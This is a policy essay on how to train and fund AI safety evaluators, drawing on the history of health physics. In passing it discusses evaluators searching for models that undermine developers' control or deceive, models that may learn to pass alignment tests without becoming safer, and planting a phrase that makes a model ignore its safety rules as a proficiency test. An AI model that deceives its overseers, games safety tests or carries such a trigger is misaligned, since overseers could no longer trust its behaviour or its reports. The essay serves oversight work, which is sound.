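The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had much less money. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million. CAISI was about to get a new director, Chris Fall, in April 2026, according to Transformer's newsletter *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, which is critical of official testing. OpenAI is more positive and credits tests by CAISI and AISI with concrete improvements to its systems. Although OpenAI has an interest in presenting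 these partnerships as a success, it also has direct knowledge of the changes it made.

The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers and policy officials as well as technical specialists. It was also buying outside technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, through a tender of about €9 million.

Developers have their own evaluation teams but don't publish comparable staff numbers. Commercial firms also do some of the work. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and leave out things such as how often a model writes insecure software.

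Pay differs greatly between employers. METR (2026) advertised a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff, and was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more. AISI's research posts in 2025 paid roughly £65,000 to £145,000, or about $87,000 to $195,000 at the exchange rate implied by the October funding announcement. AISI's highest salary was therefore about two-thirds of METR's lowest. London is cheaper than the San Francisco Bay Area, but not by enough to explain the whole gap.

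METR pays high salaries because it recruits from the same pool of people as AI companies. METR's *Careers* page describes its salaries as competitive with those at the top AI companies. METR cannot offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing company. Governments can offer influence and access to classified information, but someone who joins AISI for those reasons may still give up a great deal of money.

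The field is so small that conflicts of interest are common. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined after it had finished, and that METR takes no funding from the leading developers. AI companies argue that their former employees make good evaluators. Their experience probably does help, but it also means they may have friends or future employers at the company they are evaluating.

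### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the danger may depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo believes tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from the solution it proposes, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

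In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its reports. METR's position was stronger than in the spring, when any of the four companies in METR's study could have quietly withdrawn before approving the use of its confidential information.

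METR had access to evidence that it could not publish. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers have to trust METR's reading of the evidence they can't see.

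OpenAI's agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work.

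Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff can use at least one unreleased model and read its raw "chain of thought", the text it produces while working through a problem. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

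OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and decides whether they can see anything beyond the agreed material. It can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that remain internal. In return, Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. Transluce cautions that this is not the same access employees have. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

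Apollo's evaluators at OpenAI can talk to employees and use what they hear as leads, but they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to hold Anthropic to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges compares evaluators with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. METR acknowledges its staff's social ties to AI companies. It also admitted that in its spring study it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

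A team of six is tiny compared with a large AI developer, and the companies are planning for many more evaluators. In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is $400 million a year, enough to pay about 1,400 people METR's lowest advertised salary if all of it went to salaries. The real number of jobs will be much lower, but could still be several times AISI's technical staff. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its evaluators will have to show that they can report problems with a product their colleagues recommend.

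### Fellowships, courses and degrees

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is one of the largest routes into AI safety research. Since late 2021 it has paired people with experienced researchers for about ten weeks of full-time research, mainly in Berkeley. Many then continue for another six months or more. Marius Hobbhahn took part before co-founding Apollo Research. MATS covers all of AI safety, so a fellow might study how models work internally or government policy rather than learn to run evaluations.

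Anthropic runs its own fellowship, which lasts four months and pays much better. Fellows work on a project under the company's researchers and receive a computing budget. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is closer to an ordinary course. It brings about 30 people to London for four or five weeks of programming exercises. In the part on evaluations, participants write test questions, run them with Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and build an agent that tries to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Anyone can use the exercises online.

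| Route | Length | Support | Intake | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 10 weeks, often extended | About $12,000 for 10 weeks (2024) | Roughly 100 a round (2025) | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy |
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | $3,850 a week (2026) | 10 to 15 planned for the first group (2025) | Anthropic |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks | Travel, housing and meals | About 30 | Coefficient Giving |
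| UK-funded doctorate | About 4 years | At least £20,780 a year (2025–26) | Varies by university | UK government |

MATS has published the most useful career figures. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), some of them as independent researchers. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who did not reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed. The results of the AEC's last survey of health physics fellows are far less uncertain because 93% of the fellows replied.

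The survey also can't show how many of the 72 became evaluators. Like the AEC's surveys, it covered only people who had won a place, so it can't show what they would have done without one.

Anthropic reported that more than 40% of its first group of fellows joined the company full-time and that more than 80% produced a paper. If the group was the planned size, 40% is only four to six people. The hiring rate is also a poor measure of the supply of independent evaluators, because a fellow who joins Anthropic can improve the company's own tests but leaves outside evaluators such as METR with one fewer person to hire. ARENA's reports rely heavily on what participants say before and after the course, which is better evidence of what they think they have learned than of where they end up working.

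University degrees supply much of the background knowledge, but few prepare people specifically for this work. King's College London and Imperial College began a joint doctoral programme in safe and trusted AI in 2019. It emphasises methods that represent knowledge and reasoning explicitly, which are rather different from the large language models that evaluators now mostly work on. A doctorate is also slow. A student who began in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, would have been finishing when companies were first letting evaluators into their offices.

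Government placements mostly train people for policy work. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places specialists in US federal agencies and congressional offices, usually for a year or more. A fellow may learn how an agency uses evaluations without ever running one. This training is still useful, because evaluations have little effect if the officials who receive the results can't interpret them.

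That leaves most of the practical teaching to employers. METR advertises for evaluators with strong software engineering skills, speed and attention to detail, but does not require a degree. Its general application process involves one to three work tests and, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks. METR also pays for staff to take courses, including courses on AI safety. The hiring process is a sensible way to find people who can do the job quickly, but it favours applicants who are already good engineers, and METR staff must take time away from evaluations to teach them the rest.

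### Certificates and standards

AI safety evaluators do not need a licence. No organisation accredits people or firms to assess what AI models can do, according to The State of AI, a commentary site. Employers judge applicants by their past work and by in-house tests, which governments and the public cannot easily check.

In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for a profession of AI assurance, the wider business of checking that AI systems work as they should. The government planned for a group of experts and industry bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills the work requires. These could later become the basis for certifying individuals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The government had earlier estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance and employed about 12,500 people. Most of them do work such as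 checking recruitment software for bias or helping companies comply with regulations, so a certificate designed for the whole industry might include little about catastrophic risks.

Auditors have moved faster. In 2025 ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, introduced a certificate in AI auditing for people who already held a recognised audit qualification. Someone with the certificate could check whether a developer had followed its own safety procedures, which is part of an embedded evaluator's job. But the certificate does not show that its holder could find a dangerous ability that a model had not displayed in earlier tests.

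Evaluators' own organisations have focused on the conditions of each evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of their work. Transluce will use it to document the limits OpenAI imposed. METR contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules help readers decide how far to trust a report, but they do not show that the person who ran the tests was competent.

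In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to pass. An exam that required one approved way of telling the difference would certify people in a method that might not work.

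The State of AI replies that somebody first had to write the criteria auditors now use to check companies' information security. Both arguments can be right, because evaluation includes some well-understood skills. An examiner could already test whether a candidate can find a bug in a transcript, work out how many attempts a test needs, or notice that a safety case does not support its conclusion.

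## What does this history suggest for training AI safety evaluators?

The most useful parts of the AEC program to copy are probably its supervised laboratory work and its practice of teaching people from neighbouring fields together as a class. Its pace is a poorer model, because the AEC trained only about 36 people a year, and each usually needed a year or more before starting work, while Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028.

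These lessons are largely inferences, because writers on AI auditing have tended to look to other professions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on forensic science, accounting and drug regulation. It also cites the US nuclear regulator, but on how to check a computer model of a reactor against experiments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws mostly on financial auditing, with some ideas from arms control.

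### Teaching people from other fields

The AEC paid physicists, chemists and engineers to learn a neighbouring subject. AI evaluation also draws on several fields. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, until recently CAISI), employs software engineers, AI researchers, measurement scientists and specialists in cybersecurity and biology, according to its parent agency, NIST. But the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found no clear and accessible route into AI auditing, although courses in neighbouring subjects teach some of the skills.

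The case against paying for a year's study is that the best-prepared people don't need it. A good software engineer can take METR's work tests now, and a stipend would mostly pay them to start later. The money would probably make more difference to a microbiologist or a statistician who has never run a test on a language model. The AEC never found out which of its fellows would have entered health physics anyway, so we can't tell from its history how much difference the money would make.

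Practising evaluators should help design the courses. The UK government found that firms train their own AI auditors because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. The AEC avoided that problem by putting laboratory staff and professors on the same board and making every university meet its requirements.

But a board of practitioners can pass on its blind spots. Almost nobody on the AEC's board represented a hospital, and the profession remained weak in medical radiation. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar gap in AI, where plans for independent evaluation focus on the leading developers and catastrophic risks but neglect the schools, employers and public agencies that use the models. They also warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends and ideas about risk. A board for AI courses would therefore need some members from outside that circle, even if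 they knew less about the newest models.

People who already have jobs need shorter training than the AEC's advanced fellowships, which reached only 30 people. In AI, experienced security testers and auditors may be the quickest to train. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends extra training for professors and graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income. The paper proposes letting people without a certificate work on audits in limited roles, so they can learn before qualifying.

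### Working where the hazard is

A classroom exercise can teach someone to run a test, but its program and expected answer are usually tidy. In a real evaluation, the tools crash, the documents are incomplete and a developer disputes the findings. Evaluators also need to see how a company monitors the models it uses internally. These are good reasons for a placement, and the AEC's three-month placements may have been too short.

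The AEC owned the laboratories where its fellows trained, so it could arrange for the laboratories to take a new group every summer. AI companies own the most capable models and decide who gets access to them. A company that hesitates to let six experienced evaluators publish what they find is unlikely to welcome 20 beginners. If it did, it could use the placements to recruit the best of them.

Outside evaluators and government institutes could take some trainees, but they have few supervisors. If ten of the 100 or so technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute each supervised two trainees a year, one at a time, for three months each, the institute could take 20 people a year. It might choose to skip some years, as several of the AEC's laboratories did.

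The American centre is in a weaker position. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A trainee there might see important work but would learn little about giving the public an independent opinion.

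Trainees would be safer with two placements, at least one of them outside an AI developer. Fellows who had seen how another organisation worked would more easily recognise a bad practice. They would also have somewhere else to ask for a job, which Karl Morgan's account of 1971 suggests can matter.

### Measuring without a common unit

Two health physicists with working meters could measure the same gamma rays and get about the same number of roentgens, but AI evaluators have no equivalent unit of risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

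A pass rate also ignores how often people make a particular kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose this correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that make such a request

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which were more than 100 times as common. The formula implies that about one in 110 of all queries would be a request for sexual content that the model complied with, compared with about one in 90,000 for self-harm. The paper prints a much lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs. These frequencies can't be added together to give a total risk, because one harmful answer may do far more damage than another.

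This is a disadvantage, but the AEC did not wait for settled science either. The permissible dose changed while early fellows were starting their careers, and converting rads to rems required a judgement about biology. But the fellows could measure radiation reliably, even when experts disagreed about its effects. AI evaluators often also lack reliable measurements, so their courses would need to spend more time on whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

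Marshall Brucer's mannequins, which held a known amount of radioactive material, suggest one way to train AI safety evaluators. An examiner could plant a known flaw in an AI model, such as a phrase that makes it ignore its safety rules, and give copies to several teams. The examiner could then see which teams had found the flaw without needing a unit of risk.

Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar, based on the proficiency tests that forensic laboratories take. Where possible, examiners would mix the tests into ordinary work so that evaluators did not know which cases were tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement would not prove them right, since they might all have learned the same mistake. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise during a model's training. Still,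 a trainee who kept missing planted flaws would not be ready to work alone.

### Skills that go out of date

Much of what an AEC fellow learned stayed true. It still takes 1.2 cm of lead to halve the gamma rays from cobalt-60. But leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A student on a one-year course might see six from each company, and some of the tests taught in the first term could be too easy for new models by the last.

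IFP, a Washington think tank, is more optimistic and expects that the government could run its test suites for many years before they needed major updates, so the government could move staff from building tests to running them. METR's experience with its time-horizon measure makes that doubtful. The software that runs the tests may remain useful longer than the tasks, though, and statistics and experimental design will remain useful even longer.

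A sensible course would teach those subjects first and cover current tools during the placement. It would also reverse the AEC's proportions, with perhaps three months of classes and nine months of supervised work. A long academic year made more sense for the AEC because its textbooks were still accurate when the year ended.

AI systems can also do some of the work, such as writing test code and reading transcripts. Many beginners would otherwise learn by doing these tasks. IFP notes that evaluators may have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it found an answer by brute force, or failed because the question was flawed. A second AI system could read those pages in minutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that automation could make audits cheaper, though auditors might spend the savings on more computing power.

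Automated transcript readers could reduce the number of evaluators needed, so a large programme might train people for jobs that disappear. But somebody must still check the automated reader. It may miss the same things as the model whose transcripts it reads, especially if the same company trained both. Cheap Geiger counters posed a milder version of the same problem in 1950. Trainees should read some transcripts themselves, compare their conclusions with the automated reader's, and learn where it goes wrong.

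### Higher pay elsewhere

The AEC paid for the fellowships and, through its contractors, for many of the jobs that followed. No government plays both roles in AI. IFP's budget for the US centre assumes a typical technical salary of $195,200, about two-thirds of the lowest salary METR advertises, and METR is trying to keep up with what AI developers pay. IFP suggests special pay arrangements for senior researchers, but these would not help much in recruiting people for their first jobs.

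A government could pay for a year's training, only for an AI developer to hire the graduate. The AEC could tolerate such losses because a health physicist who moved to a hospital still protected people there. An evaluator who joins a developer may also make its models safer, but the public would have one fewer independent evaluator. Independent evaluation is scarcer in AI than it was in radiation protection, where others could more easily repeat a meter reading.

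Requiring graduates to work for the government or a nonprofit for two years would keep some of them there, but it would also put off applicants with better offers, probably including some of the best. The alternative is to create public-interest jobs that pay more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre outside the ordinary civil service, which could recruit from the same pool as industry. This resembles the AEC's arrangement, in which the government paid for the laboratories and contractors employed the staff.

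### How fast could a programme train people?

MATS, the AI safety research fellowship, already trains people much faster than the AEC program did. The AEC program had 910 fellows over about 25 years, or about 36 a year, while MATS trained 446 people in four years, or about 112 a year. A recent MATS group had about 120 fellows, and the program is moving to three groups a year, which would bring it to about 360 fellows a year.

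| Programme | People a year | Time each | Years of training provided annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC fellowships, 1948–73 | 36 | 1.5 years on average | 55 |
| MATS, first four years | 112 | About 10 weeks | 21 |
| MATS, three groups of 120 | 360 | 10 to 12 weeks | 78 |

MATS would thus take ten times as many people as the AEC did, but provide only about 1.4 times as much training. These figures leave out the extensions many MATS fellows receive, and they include fellows in all areas of AI safety research. If a fifth of the 360 became evaluators, which is only a guess, MATS would supply 72 a year, twice the AEC's output.

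The number of evaluators needed depends on how thorough the evaluations are. IFP estimates that the US centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. About $52 million of that would fund its four main areas of work, at roughly $350,000 per technical employee, including overheads. That implies about 150 posts, though some would involve standards or international work rather than testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the cost of an enlarged centre at $67 million to $155 million a year.

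Private audits would need more people. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a moderately thorough audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. At IFP's rate, $1 million would pay about three people for a year, so auditing ten developers would take about 30 people. Continuous oversight might cost several million dollars for each developer. At $5 million each, ten developers would need about 140 people, or fewer if much of the money went to computing.

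Together, the centre and continuous oversight would need about 290 people. If every AEC fellow who stayed in the field (82% of 36 a year) had gone to them, filling those posts would have taken about ten years. That is too slow for a field whose tests change every few months, but 290 is few enough that a well-funded programme could make a large difference. Evaluating AI wherever schools, hospitals and employers use it, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, would take far more people.

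The legal deadlines will arrive before any new year-long course produces graduates. A class that began in autumn 2027 would finish in autumn 2028, after Illinois's requirement had started. California has passed a law that lets organisations seek official recognition as independent verifiers by 2028, though it does not require developers to use them. The only training likely to help with the first audits is short courses for experienced people.

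### One profession or several?

The UK government wants AI assurance to become a profession. In June 2026 it set up a planned consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) argues that people now have to work out the job for themselves, with no agreed skills, career path or professional body. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance, but individual evaluators would also benefit from a qualification that new employers recognised.

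A single profession could also set conflict-of-interest rules that still apply when people change jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements for subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People could then keep the qualification when they moved between an AI company, a government institute and an outside evaluator.

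The opposing view is that AI safety evaluators already belong to professions. A security tester who examines an AI agent has much in common with other security testers, and an auditor who checks whether a company followed its procedures needs auditing skills more than machine learning skills. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* acknowledges that assurance matters across several professions. The consortium has not yet decided whether to certify people or register them, and the UK government thinks it may be too early to create a regulated professional body.

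H. F. Smyth made much the same argument against a separate society for health physicists in 1953. He lost partly because isolated graduates wanted colleagues to talk to. Most specialists in catastrophic AI risk work for a few organisations and already know each other. They may have less use for a society until more of them work alone in companies or state agencies, much as Francis Bradley worked alone at Ohio State.

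For now, the stronger case is for a specialty with a shared code of ethics and practical tests. Someone who checks recruitment software for bias and someone who looks for deception in an unreleased model both need to understand evidence, but their daily work differs more than a health physicist's did from one laboratory to another. This fits the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues to approve organisations only for particular kinds of work. The history of health physics also favours waiting, because the AEC had been paying fellows for more than ten years before the first certification examination, which gave the examiners plenty of careers to study.

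### Three possible programmes

The table gives three designs with illustrative intakes. The cost of computing is the largest uncertainty. MATS will give fellows $6,400 a month in early 2027 and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. At those rates, a year costs up to $268,800 per person, excluding teaching and housing. The AEC spent less, about $47,000 per fellowship year in 2024 dollars, partly because its laboratories already had the reactors.

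| | Conversion fellowship | Course for people in post | Laboratory residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 2 months | 2 years |
| New people a year | 60 | 200 | 15 |
| Costs included | Stipend and computing | Computing | Salary and overheads |
| Annual cost | Up to $16 million | Up to $6.4 million | About $10.5 million |
| Cost per person | Up to $269,000 | Up to $32,000 | About $700,000 |
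| Main funder | Levy on developers | Employers, with grants for small ones | Government |

The conversion fellowship most closely resembles the AEC's fellowships. It would take graduates in subjects such as biology, statistics and engineering, teach them together for three months and then give them two placements. It would attract people who might not otherwise enter the field, but it would depend on finding enough hosts for the placements. Even if it spent only half the maximum on computing, it would cost slightly more than the US centre's entire annual budget.

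The course for people who already have jobs could start soonest. Security testers, auditors and scientists would study for two months while their employers paid their salaries, then take a practical examination in which they looked for planted flaws. The course would cost much less per person, but it would add few people to the workforce, since most students would return to their old jobs. Small evaluation groups would need grants to take part because they could hardly spare anyone.

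Residents at a national laboratory would spend two years running real evaluations at a competitive salary, so much of the $700,000 would buy useful work as well as training. This design would produce the most experienced evaluators and keep them from working for developers for a while. But it would produce very few of them, and a government that disliked their findings could cut the budget.

The course for people already in the job should come first, because it could help before the 2028 deadlines. The conversion fellowship has the stronger case for long-term funding if its early graduates do well. A residency makes sense only if the government is willing to create the laboratory for other reasons as well.

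Developers should pay for most of the training, since they create the risk and can afford it, but they should not choose the fellows or the courses. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fee that goes into a pooled fund, which a separate administrator would distribute. Part of the money would be reserved for training, new evaluators and better methods. The conversion fellowship and the short course together would cost up to $22.5 million a year, less than 6% of what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend annually on evaluation.

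The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) favors a voluntary fee. This would be easier to start because it avoids a fight in Congress, but a company could stop paying after a critical report. Developers may accept more than a voluntary fee, since Anthropic has called for licensed evaluators and pooled funding, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. If the fee were compulsory, companies could still press Congress to lower it, which would shrink the fund.

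A programme funded by the government would not depend on developers for money, but it would still depend on politicians. The AEC's fellowships lost their first administrator in 1950 because of a rider to a spending bill, and the US testing centre's recent troubles show that political interference is still a risk. A university consortium like ORINS could run the programme with some independence from both developers and politicians. It should pay the fellows directly, so that a host could not stop the stipend of someone who reported a problem.

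The consortium should also follow the people it turns down. MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025, but only 123 replied, and according to an analysis of the results, those who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful. Each year, a new programme could give 40 places to the strongest applicants and fill another 20 by drawing lots among the next 40. After six years it would have 120 people who had won a place by lot and 120 who had lost to compare.

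If 70% of the winners and 50% of the losers had become evaluators, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The programme could also invite both groups to look for the same planted flaws. These comparisons would show whether the training had brought people into the field and whether they were any better at the work, neither of which the AEC ever found out about its fellows.
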